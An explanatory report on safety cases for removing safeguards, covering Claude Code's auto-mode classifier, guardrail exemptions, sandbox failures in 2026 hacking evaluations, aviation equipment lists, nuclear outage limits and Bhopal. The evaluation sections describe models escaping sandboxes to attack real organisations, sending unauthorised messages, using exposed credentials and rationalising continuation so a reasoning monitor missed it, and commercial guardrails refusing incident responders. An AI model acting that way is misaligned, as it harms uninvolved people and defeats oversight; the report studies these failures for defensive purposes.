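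Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

The testers and the classifier judged the same commands, so the results also show how much the prompts would add to the classifier. The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. This is strong evidence that ordinary prompts add little once the classifier is running, although the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users.

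Evidence from real sessions points the same way but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Differences in users and tasks could explain some of that gap. Anthropic also carried out or commissioned all of this research on its own product. The developer Simon Willison (2026) asked for more independent confirmation of a related result on attacks hidden in the material an agent reads.

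Many users had also stopped using the prompts as intended. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed. The prompts would catch only about 10% of dangerous commands if those commands were spread evenly across sessions and real users behaved like the testers. A safety case that relied on careful human review of every command would have been wrong long before anyone proposed removing the prompts, so the classifier doesn't have to be very good to improve on them.

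Whether the classifier is good enough is a separate question, and its measured error rates vary greatly. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, supplied the synthetic attacks in the third row.

| Test of the classifier | Dangerous actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real cases in which Claude overstepped its instructions | 17% | 0.4%, measured on 10,000 ordinary actions |
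| 1,053 dangerous commands from the study with paid testers | 11% | Not given |
| Apollo's attacks, after Anthropic strengthened the classifier | 7%, down from 12% | Not given |
| 253 actions in Ji and colleagues' tasks | 81.0% | 19.8% |

The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. Ji and colleagues chose tasks in which permitted and forbidden targets were easy to confuse, and they attribute their much higher figure to that difference rather than to an error by Anthropic. Auto mode sends only some kinds of action to the classifier, and 36.8% of the actions in their test were never reviewed for that reason. The classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions it did review. They ran their test before Anthropic published its August improvements, so the current classifier may do better. A safety case should use a rate measured on the kind of work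 it covers.

Convenience also influenced the classifier's design. Its fast first stage, on its own, missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. A second stage reconsiders whatever the first one flags, which cut false alarms to 0.4% but more than doubled the miss rate, to 17%. The trade may still be worthwhile, because false alarms at the old rate might have driven users back to having no checks at all.

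Anthropic accepts that the change doesn't suit everyone. A classifier that missed 17% was a large improvement for users who had switched off every check, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully read each command. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Guardrails that blocked the defenders

In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) identified the intruder as an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity test. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's staff tried to use leading commercial models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers'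 guardrails blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an incident responder from an attacker.

The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. They ran it on their own hardware and finished an analysis in hours that would usually take days. A smaller company without suitable hardware might not have been able to do this.

The guardrails clearly hindered defence here, and a safety case that covers only attacks would leave out this kind of harm. But removing them for everyone would also help attackers. The provider could instead exempt only defenders whose identity it has checked, and test how easily someone else could obtain the exemption. Hugging Face says its experience is no argument against safety measures on hosted models, and advises defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident.

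A provider also can't work out from one incident how often its guardrails block legitimate investigations. It would need to count those investigations, measure how much time each one loses, and compare the total loss with the attacks the guardrails prevent. If attackers can get equally good help from open-weight models, the guardrails prevent fewer attacks than the number of blocks suggests. Clymer and colleagues' misuse case accounts for this by subtracting the risk in a world without the assistant.

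One safeguard can also interfere with another. Anthropic ran its desktop agent Claude Cowork inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that kept the agent away from most of the user's files. This isolation also prevented companies' security software from monitoring the agent. Anthropic kept the virtual machine and let administrators export activity logs, though it concedes that the logs are not the same as live monitoring.

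### When the benefit is worth the risk

A company using the last argument accepts that removing the safeguard makes the system more dangerous. It has to put an upper limit on the added risk, show that the benefit depends on removing the safeguard, and show that the total risk stays acceptable.

Anthropic reports that auto mode users in organisations ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program), though this may partly reflect which developers chose to use auto mode. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* adds that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. This measures convenience fairly directly, but more uninterrupted work is a benefit only if the work is good. Anthropic also argues that not deploying agents means giving up more as they become able to do the work of a person or a team, which is a legitimate consideration.

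The estimate of added risk is usually the weakest part of the argument, because the harm may be rare and large, while the benefit occurs every day and is easy to count. Suppose the chatbot company adopts the faster classifier that misses 4%, and each successful campaign does $10 million of damage. The extra 0.4 successes a year would cost $4 million. If the damage estimate is ten times too low, they would cost $40 million, and faster replies may no longer be worth it.

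It also matters who bears the risk. When Uber dropped the second operator, the company gained more test cars, while pedestrians who had no say in the decision bore part of the risk. A Claude Code user who turns off the prompts mostly endangers their own work, but the agent may also have access to a colleague's files or a customer's data.

The chatbot company could decide that faster replies justify a higher limit than one success a year. But then it would be changing its definition of "safe enough", and it should make that decision openly.

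### Choosing a test

Four kinds of test can support these arguments, and each has different blind spots.

| Test | What it shows best | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation test | How the whole system performs without the safeguard | Rare failures and real users' behaviour |
| Running the reduced system in parallel | Where its decisions differ on real traffic | How people would behave if the safeguard were gone |
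| Staged removal | How real users and staff respond | Rare or hidden harm |
| Attack testing | Weaknesses in the safeguards that remain | How often real attackers would find them |

In a parallel run, the company keeps using the full system and feeds the same traffic to a copy without the safeguard, whose decisions it records but doesn't act on. The chatbot company could have a second team of reviewers work without seeing the classifier's flags, then compare the two teams' findings. This adds no risk for the public. But when the real classifier blocks an answer, the second team can't see what the attacker would have done if the answer had gone through.

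Attack testing fills some of that gap. Apollo first shared successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier against them. Apollo then tested the classifier on other attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the unseen attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. A company that tests only on attacks it has already defended against learns little about how well its classifier handles new ones.

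Staged removal exposes people to the reduced system, so it should come after the other tests. Uber's cars had a one-second delay before emergency braking to prevent needless hard stops. When Uber resumed testing, it shortened the delay in steps, checking the effects, before removing it, and reported no increase in false alarms. The cars were limited to 25 mph, compared with 45 mph at the time of the crash, so the result may not hold at higher speeds.

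Anthropic also moved in stages. Its *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature as a research preview for Team customers and still advised using it in isolated environments. The feature became the default on individual and Team plans in August 2026 and on all plans later, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Users can switch back to prompts, and Claude Code itself resumes prompting after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. This fallback addresses excessive blocking but not dangerous actions that the classifier misses.

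A small first stage may also reveal very little. If the chatbot company removed the classifier for 5% of its users, and they attracted 5% of the campaigns, it would expect 4.5 successes a year among them, compared with 90 a year after full removal. There would be a 69% chance of none in the first month. Attackers might also hear about the unprotected accounts and move to them. The company would learn more by running the classifier on those users' conversations after each reply had gone out, and having reviewers count the dangerous answers without seeing the classifier's flags.

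The safeguard also has to work when it is restored. If the company stops retraining the classifier during a six-month trial, it can switch the old one back on in minutes, but it can no longer assume that the classifier misses only 2%.

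## Safeguards switched off for particular users or tests

A developer may keep a safeguard for the public and switch it off for a few people or for a test. For example, a vaccine laboratory may need answers that a biology filter would block, and a team measuring how well a model can hack has to let it try. An exemption removes the safeguard entirely for the accounts it covers, so it can matter even when those accounts are few.

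### Why an exemption needs its own safety case

Suppose the chatbot company switches off the classifier for some research customers. With all three layers working, 0.04% of misuse campaigns succeed. If reviewers miss 90% of campaigns when they have no flags, as guessed earlier, 9% succeed without the classifier, which is 225 times as many. The company allows one success a year, and the public service already accounts for 0.4 of it, so the research accounts can add at most six campaigns a year. To claim that they will stay within that limit, the company needs to know who holds the accounts, how easily an outsider could steal one, and how the accounts are still monitored, which its evidence about the public chatbot doesn't cover.

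The source of the danger can change too. Clymer and colleagues' misuse safety case is about people who want to use an assistant to do harm. In a test of hacking ability, the testers are trustworthy, and the danger comes from the model, which has been told to attack one target and may attack another.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that running a model without its release safeguards is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". In GSN, a claim that the evaluation is contained would replace the claims about classifiers and would need its own evidence. Without that written claim, no one would have to show that the evaluation is contained.

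### Exemptions for vetted users

Anthropic planned for exemptions when it introduced its biological-weapons classifiers in May 2025. It considers organisations it already has a relationship with for exemption, and checks that they are legitimate, have basic security and have followed its usage policy. Anthropic exempts those that pass from certain classifier actions only, keeps monitoring them, and reserves the right to turn the classifiers back on.

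Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) lists abuse of these exemptions as one way an attacker might get sustained help with a weapon. The company judged such abuse unlikely given its safeguards. As one precaution, it pays outside firms to look for leaked API keys (the codes that let software use a model), especially keys belonging to exempted organisations. Leaked keys matter because vetting shows only that the organisation is trustworthy, and anyone who gets its key may also get the exemption.

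OpenAI has a similar scheme for security work, called Trusted Access for Cyber. It added Hugging Face to the scheme after the July intrusion, when commercial models refused to help Hugging Face's staff analyse the attack (OpenAI, 2026). The Cloud Security Alliance points out that guardrails constrained the people responding to the incident but not the models that attacked.

### Contractors without classifiers

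Anthropic also had a much larger exemption that it had not intended. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the gap, which the company covered in its August 2026 Risk Report. For eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, the biological-weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of them could hold open-ended conversations, not just rate a fixed set of answers.

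The cause was a software flag meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the people who review misuse never saw the traffic. A single flag could therefore disable both blocking and later review, even though they look like separate layers.

| | Vetted users | Contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Who checked them | Anthropic, by hand | Outside vendors |
| What was off | Certain classifier actions | Blocking and logging |
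| What still watched them | Continued monitoring | No review; only the raw transcripts remained |
| Place in the risk assessment | A listed route for attackers | Absent until August 2026 |

In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic wrote that it manually vetted the users whose outputs the classifiers didn't restrict, but it had not manually vetted the contractors. The argument that attackers were unlikely to exploit an exemption applied only to the exemptions the company knew about.

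To find out whether anyone had taken advantage of the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and another 378 from red-teaming, leaving 62. Staff read all 62, along with a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations involved material that could be used for good or harm. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

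This is fairly reassuring, but least so for vendors' red-teaming work, where an attacker was most likely to be. Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Someone in that role could have asked for dangerous information as part of the job, and staff read only 30 of the 378 flagged transcripts from such work. Even if those 30 were a random sample and all harmless, up to about 34 of the 378 could still have been harmful, at 95% confidence.

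In a separate incident, a few contractors did misuse their access. They exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could access Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without classifiers to block biological misuse. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and cut off this access the same day.

Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms in its previous risk report, in February. It has since revised its estimate of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low", and it says the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about. A company might find some of these problems by comparing the number of conversations its models hold with the number its classifiers check, which should reveal a gap as large as 133 million.

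### Why testers switch safeguards off

Developers have good reason to test models without safeguards, because a classifier that blocks a hacking exercise also keeps testers from learning much about the model's ability. ExploitGym tests whether models can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI runs it without its production classifiers to measure the model's underlying ability and decide which safeguards a release would need. A developer that tested only the protected version could also wrongly conclude that the model couldn't hack when a filter had stopped it. Its safety case would then argue that the model lacks the ability (an inability argument), when the evidence shows only that the filter blocked it (a control argument).

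The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models. According to its *Incident Report*, it disables the developers' cybersecurity classifiers and has also given models open internet access in these tests, because a capable human attacker would have that access.

The safety case for the test itself has to be a control argument, with containment strong enough for the highest level of capability the test might reveal. It can't be an inability argument, because nobody knows yet what the model can do.

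Such tests are also more likely than ordinary use to lead a model to misbehave. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that these tests favour persistence and finding ways around obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times. Some of the tasks may be impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that came up in the models' unauthorised messages to one another during the July incident, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. The models also had far more computation to spend on each task than OpenAI's products allow.

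### Three sets of tests in 2026

In 2026, models taking hacking tests at Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI reached real systems outside the tests and acted against uninvolved people or organisations.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off | Misuse classifiers and monitoring | Production classifiers, system prompts, review of risky actions, monitoring of the model's reasoning | The developers' cybersecurity classifiers |
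| What was left | Isolation from the internet; the model's safety training | A sandbox without direct internet access; general security monitoring | A sandbox protecting AISI's own systems; general security monitoring |
| What was wrong with it | Misconfiguration left the internet open | Unknown flaws | AISI had opened the internet on purpose |
| How it came to light | A search of old transcripts | A security alert, eight days after the intrusion into Hugging Face began | A security alert, three days after the behaviour began |

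All three gave the same reason for switching off the classifiers, which was to measure what the model could do.

Anthropic ran its tests in environments built by an outside firm, Irregular. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company noticed. Anthropic found out in July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents involving six runs.

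That search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic came across them in August while collecting material for an outside review. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic concluded that it had been relying largely on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. It had very little evidence that this layer worked. Checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have been a simple proof test, and Anthropic accepts that this could have helped reveal the problem sooner. In a letter to the company, the office of US Representative Casar wrote that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The criticism seems fair, since the January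 incident went unnoticed for more than six months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had contacted by the end of July hadn't noticed anything either.

OpenAI, by contrast, had tested its sandbox. Models inside it had no direct connection to the internet but could install software packages through a service on OpenAI's network, because some of the work required it. This was a small exemption from the isolation, and the service had flaws that nobody knew about.

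OpenAI did have signs that the isolation was failing:

- In late May, an internal team saw a model getting internet access that it wasn't supposed to have.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity. On-call staff traced it to the test and decided that the test could continue, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports.
- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that the package service had been compromised. They fixed the flaws they knew of.

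OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and models were back on the internet the next day. If the company had had a safety case that included the claim "models in this sandbox cannot reach the internet", what the team saw in May would have contradicted it, and someone would have had to justify running more tests. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know the significance of what others had already seen. OpenAI now says that some of the early signals should have led to an earlier response.

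AISI's sandbox worked, in that no model tried to break out of it or attack AISI's own systems. But it wasn't meant to protect anyone else, and AISI had left the internet open so that models could download tools. Models took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those were among the 43 runs involving Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a rate of about one in five. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

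AISI had judged open internet access acceptable with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. As with Ariane 5, the reasons for the old decision stopped applying when the rest of the system changed, even though nobody had relaxed the test conditions.

### When the model is the last layer

Once a model could reach the internet, its own training was often the only remaining safeguard. Anthropic's models had kept their safety training, but the open connection weakened that safeguard too, because it made the prompt false. A model told there was no internet access had reason to mistake real systems for part of the exercise. One misconfiguration therefore removed the isolation and interfered with the model's judgement. Listing the two layers as independent would not reveal this common-cause failure.

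At first Anthropic thought this explained most of what happened, and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It later decided it had trusted the models' stated beliefs too much. The models had tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had been reckless about possible harm.

To test this, researchers reran the models from points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real had little effect on Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 was more responsive, and went ahead with the attack much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. A third model had stopped on its own in the original test but carried on in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

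Anthropic also built a simulated exercise in which the only solution was outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The company is unsure how well these figures predict behaviour on real systems. Even so, a safety case for a hacking test should not rely on the model's own restraint as the last layer of protection when it may fail that often.

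### Would the missing safeguards have helped?

Both companies say that the safeguards they had switched off would have made a large difference. In July, Anthropic said that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour. It later tested several of them on the three incidents it had studied in depth:

| Safeguard | Result |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity classifiers from Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
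| Auto mode's classifiers | Would have blocked two |
| New live monitor that can block actions | Catches the behaviour reliably |
| New monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards | Would have caught two and missed Mythos 5 |

In the last result, Mythos 5 had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted its reasoning. A monitor that relies on the model's own account of events can repeat the model's mistakes.

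OpenAI reports that using ChatGPT's production system prompt and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) can reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. The company also says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

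These claims were made with hindsight. OpenAI created the test behind the first figure after the incident, and describes the experiments as preliminary. The second claim is about OpenAI's monitoring system in late August. Since early July, its researchers had used what they learned from the investigation to make that system better at finding this kind of behaviour. A fairer test would use incidents that the people improving the monitor had never seen, as Apollo did with Anthropic's auto mode.

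An earlier alert also helps only if it leads someone to stop the test, and the one on 27 June did not.

A classifier that blocks hacking would have prevented the incidents, but it would also have blocked the exercise, so the incidents don't show that the classifiers should have been on. OpenAI says its production safeguards would have flagged the models' ExploitGym answers as unsafe, which is why it had switched them off.

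The need to measure hacking ability justified switching off the classifiers, but it didn't justify going without safeguards that wouldn't have spoiled the measurement. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning and alerts a person when the model leaves the exercise hardly affects a test of hacking ability. OpenAI already monitored most of its internal coding agents this way, but hadn't extended the monitoring to these tests. An instruction to stay within the exercise might even have made the results more accurate, because a model that looks for the answers elsewhere doesn't show whether it can solve the task.

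Outside reviewers have examined only part of this. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on a total of six days that three investigators from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research spent at OpenAI's offices studying the models' behaviour. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked for a review only of events between 7 and 13 July. The warnings in May and June came before that period. OpenAI has also disclosed that, during other tests, models used exposed credentials to get into a few accounts on other services.

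Anthropic has signed a broader agreement with METR. It gives the investigators access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with them. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. AISI also intends to work with METR on a review.

### What the testers changed

Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests, and in August it asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. By default, tests should run in a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model, and someone should verify this before every evaluation. Before a long series of runs, testers should also check the containment by having the model itself try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.

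Verification is worth doing because such faults seem to be common. When Anthropic checked its recent tests, it found various misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of, although none had led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

OpenAI now puts high-risk work behind two separate layers of network isolation, so that a single flaw shouldn't let a model out. It also blocks indirect routes to the internet, such as the one through the package service. AISI will require testers to justify internet access each time, and is building finer controls over what models can reach.

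A test isolated from the internet may understate what a model could do with access to it. Anthropic's rules allow for tests that need access. In those cases, Anthropic will work with the evaluators to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves the permitted scope.

All three organisations are also adding live monitoring. Anthropic's new classifier looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks these actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning in all training and tests that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July incident.

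OpenAI has also changed how staff respond to alerts. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff let the 27 June test continue because they saw no need to stop it, whereas the new rule would require a reason to continue. People can still be too quick to dismiss an alert as false. Anthropic found that its reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training environments, and those environments then stayed in use too long.

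Anthropic also now asks testers to list the permitted targets and actions in prompts, and to write boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of statements of fact ("You do not have internet access"). If the isolation fails, the statement becomes false just when accurate information matters most, while the instruction still makes sense. Testers should also confirm that each task has a solution, so that models have less reason to look for one elsewhere.

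These practices are for evaluators. Some of Anthropic's partners also use Mythos 5 without cybersecurity safeguards for other work, and at the end of August the company was still developing similar practices for them. Anthropic's assurance that release safeguards would have blocked the incidents doesn't apply to these partners, because they don't have those safeguards.

Anthropic is building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than they should have. The contractor gap suggests that full safeguards should be the default, so that a new platform has them unless someone deliberately asks for an exemption. It also suggests that blocking and logging should have separate switches, so that turning off a safeguard can't also erase the evidence that it is off.

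## Temporary removals and the sum of small ones

Airlines and nuclear plants often operate with a safeguard out of service. An autopilot fails or a pump needs maintenance, and stopping operations until it is repaired would be expensive and sometimes no safer. Regulators and operators therefore decide in advance which equipment may be out of service, for how long, and with what extra precautions, called compensating measures.

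### Flying with a broken autopilot

An aircraft is certified as safe on the assumption that everything installed on it works. AviationPros' *Minimum Equipment Lists* dates the first exceptions to the mid-1950s, when the US authorities accepted that an aircraft with enough duplicated equipment didn't need all of it on every flight. For example, a pressurised aircraft can fly safely with its pressurisation broken if it stays at or below 10,000 feet or has oxygen for the people on board.

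A minimum equipment list sets out these exceptions. According to the US aviation regulator's guidance, *Development and Use of an Operator’s MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (FAA, 2023), each aircraft type has a master list. Each airline uses it to write its own list, which must be at least as strict. Any equipment that affects airworthiness and isn't on the airline's list must work before take-off.

EASA's *ED Decision 2014/004/R* (2014), from the European aviation regulator, includes this entry for the autopilot on non-commercial flights:

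| Column | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Autopilot | |
| Repair interval | C | Ten days, not counting the day of discovery |
| Number installed | – | Varies between aircraft |
| Number required | 0 | The aircraft may fly with none working |
| Remarks | (M) (O), with two conditions | Maintenance staff and crew both have procedures to follow; the faulty autopilot must be off; the flight must not be one that requires it |

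Suppose a pilot records the autopilot fault on 3 March. The ten days run from 4 March to the end of 13 March. Before the next flight, mechanics make sure the autopilot can't engage in the air, since a faulty autopilot could be worse than none. The crew also check the route, because some airspace requires automatic altitude control. If the autopilot is still broken on 14 March, the aircraft stays on the ground unless the operator has an extension.

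In the United States, an airline can give itself one extension on items with three-day or ten-day limits. The extension can't be longer than the original limit, and the airline should tell the FAA within 24 hours. Any further extension needs the FAA's approval.

The system is less strict about combinations of faults. Anyone proposing an item for the master list must describe the next most critical failure, and supervisors must review how many repairs each aircraft has outstanding. But when an aircraft has several faults at once, the FAA's guidance says only that staff should be aware of how they might affect one another.

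### Time limits at nuclear plants

The licence of a US nuclear plant contains similar rules, called limiting conditions for operation. Each one specifies equipment that must be available while the reactor runs. If some of that equipment fails, the operator has a fixed "completion time" to restore it, and usually must shut down the reactor if it isn't restored in time.

The licence of the FitzPatrick plant in New York State required two connections to the outside power grid and two sets of emergency diesel generators. In late September 2019, gas began building up in the oil of a transformer on one of the grid connections, probably because a part was overheating. Operators took the transformer out of service on 3 October, which gave them seven days to restore it. The plant's owner, Exelon, had no spare ready and asked the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for 21 days instead (*Emergency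 License Amendment Request*, 2019). The proposed exception covered only that connection, expired at 07:14 on 24 October, and applied only while compensating measures approved by the NRC were in place.

Shutting down was not obviously safer, because FitzPatrick would then have needed power from outside instead of supplying its own, and without the transformer, half of its normal circuits would have had none. However, the first relaxation led Exelon to request a second, which was to postpone routine tests of some of the remaining equipment until after the repair. This would avoid disturbing equipment that the plant was depending on, but any hidden faults would go undetected for longer.

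The NRC's method for setting completion times is in Regulatory Guide 1.177. The current revision is NRC's *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2021). The 2011 revision, which it replaced, measured the added risk of one outage as

(risk rate with the equipment out − normal risk rate) × time out

where the risk is of damage to the reactor core. As an invented example, suppose a plant's risk of core damage is normally 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year and rises to 5 × 10⁻⁵ while a certain pump is out. A seven-day outage then adds

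3 × 10⁻⁵ × 7/365 ≈ 5.8 × 10⁻⁷

In 2011 the NRC considered an added risk below 10⁻⁶ small for a single outage. Seven days would have been acceptable, but fourteen days would have added about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, which is over that limit. For a one-off extension, the limit was 10⁻⁵ if the plant took effective compensating measures.

Those measures could include testing the backup pump before taking the main one out, or not working on both at once. They had to be new, because a plant couldn't count the same precaution twice. The plant also had to assess the risk with and without the measures. The NRC warned against relying too heavily on procedures and staff in place of equipment. Uber relied on staff in this way when it left one operator to make up for the braking system it had switched off.

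A limit on each outage doesn't limit the number of outages. Taking the pump out for a week ten times a year would add 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ a year to the risk. Permanent changes to completion times therefore had to meet yearly limits as well.

Longer outages are also more likely to overlap. If two systems are each out for one week a year, at random times, they are both out at once for about three hours a year on average. If each is out for two weeks, the average overlap rises to about 13 hours. The risk during those hours could be very high even if the yearly average looks low. The NRC expected plants to identify the most dangerous combinations of outages in advance and restrict them. Plants also had to check for other risky combinations before each planned outage, because nobody could list them all beforehand.

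### How small increases add up

Suppose the chatbot company makes ten permanent relaxations, each of which raises the risk by 20%. Together they multiply it by

1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2

so successful misuse campaigns rise from 0.4 a year to about 2.5. The first five relaxations bring the figure to 0.995, just inside the company's limit of one a year, and the sixth takes it to 1.2. If each team compares its change only with the system as it was the week before, all ten will report the same modest increase, and nobody will notice that the sixth broke the limit.

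The joint effect of several relaxations can be worse than the multiplication predicts, because it assumes that each has the same proportional effect whatever else has changed. Suppose a misuse campaign against a chatbot takes a week, and account reviewers need two days to stop it. One team raises the daily message limit, which shortens the campaign to three days. Another team cuts the number of reviewers, so they now need four days. Either change alone would do little harm, because reviewers would still act in time. With both changes, attackers finish a day before reviewers can stop them. Account review becomes almost useless, and successes rise from 0.4 a year to about 2, although separate tests of the two changes would have found almost no effect.

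For permanent changes at nuclear plants, the NRC limits the increase in core damage frequency, the expected number of core-damage accidents per reactor per year. NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), also known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, divides proposed increases into three bands:

| Increase per reactor per year | NRC's approach |
|---|---|
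| Below 10⁻⁶ | Will consider it, even if the plant hasn't calculated its total risk |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Will consider it only if the plant can reasonably show that its total is below 10⁻⁴ |
| Above 10⁻⁵ | Will not normally consider it |

The limits for a large, early release of radioactive material are ten times lower. The NRC treats all these limits as approximate because the risk models are too uncertain for exact ones. A plant that meets them must also keep enough layers of protection and safety margin, and monitor the effects of the change.

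Limits on the absolute increase in risk have an advantage over percentage limits. If every plant could raise its risk by 20%, the most dangerous plants would get the largest allowances.

Small changes can still add up under these limits. Ten changes that each add 9 × 10⁻⁷ would all fall in the lowest band, but together they would add 9 × 10⁻⁶, close to the top of the middle band. The NRC therefore tells plants to track the total. Ideally, the risk model behind each new request includes every earlier change. If some changes aren't in the model, the plant should list each one's calculated effect, the equipment it affects, and any compensating measures or other arguments that helped justify it.

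Plants may also combine several changes in one request, so that reductions in risk offset increases. The NRC doesn't accept every trade. For example, a plant shouldn't offset a higher risk from fairly likely events, such as a burst tube in a steam generator, with better protection against unlikely ones, such as earthquakes. Similarly, the chatbot company shouldn't justify a weaker filter against everyday misuse by pointing to better protection against a rare kind of theft.

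### Pressure towards the edge

Jens Rasmussen argued in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997) that small changes to safeguards tend to loosen them rather than cancel out. He pictured an organisation's work as moving around inside a space with three boundaries. The organisation goes broke beyond the first, staff have more work than they can bear beyond the second, and accidents happen beyond the third. Managers push work away from the first boundary by cutting costs, and staff push it away from the second by saving effort. Both pressures tend to move work towards the third.

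People notice costs and effort every day, but they seldom know how close they are to an accident. Masking makes this worse, because someone who breaks a rule usually sees no bad result. A plant can become unsafe without anyone deciding that it should, because each person makes a reasonable local saving and doesn't know what savings others have made.

Rasmussen's account explains past accidents better than it predicts new ones. It doesn't specify how fast an organisation will drift, and many organisations under heavy cost pressure never have a disaster. It suggests that adding another safeguard may not help for long, because people may use up the extra margin. Rasmussen preferred to make the boundary visible, so that people could tell when they were getting close.

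### Bhopal

One of Rasmussen's examples was the disaster at Bhopal, India. On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank holding about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid, at a pesticide plant. The water set off a reaction that heated the tank, and most of the contents escaped over the city as gas. The state government later confirmed 3,787 deaths, and other estimates are several times higher. Union Carbide India Limited, a majority-owned subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, ran the plant.

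Several systems should have prevented or reduced the release:

| System | Purpose | Condition that night | Usual explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Keep the liquid cold, so that any reaction would be slow | Off since about June, with its coolant drained | To save money; the plant used the coolant elsewhere |
| Scrubber | Neutralise escaping gas with caustic soda | On standby, and too small for the release | The plant had stopped making the chemical in October |
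| Flare tower | Burn escaping gas | Disconnected, and also too small | Waiting for a replacement for a corroded pipe |
| Water sprays | Absorb gas in the open air | Working, but couldn't reach the gas outlet about 30 metres up | Inadequate design |

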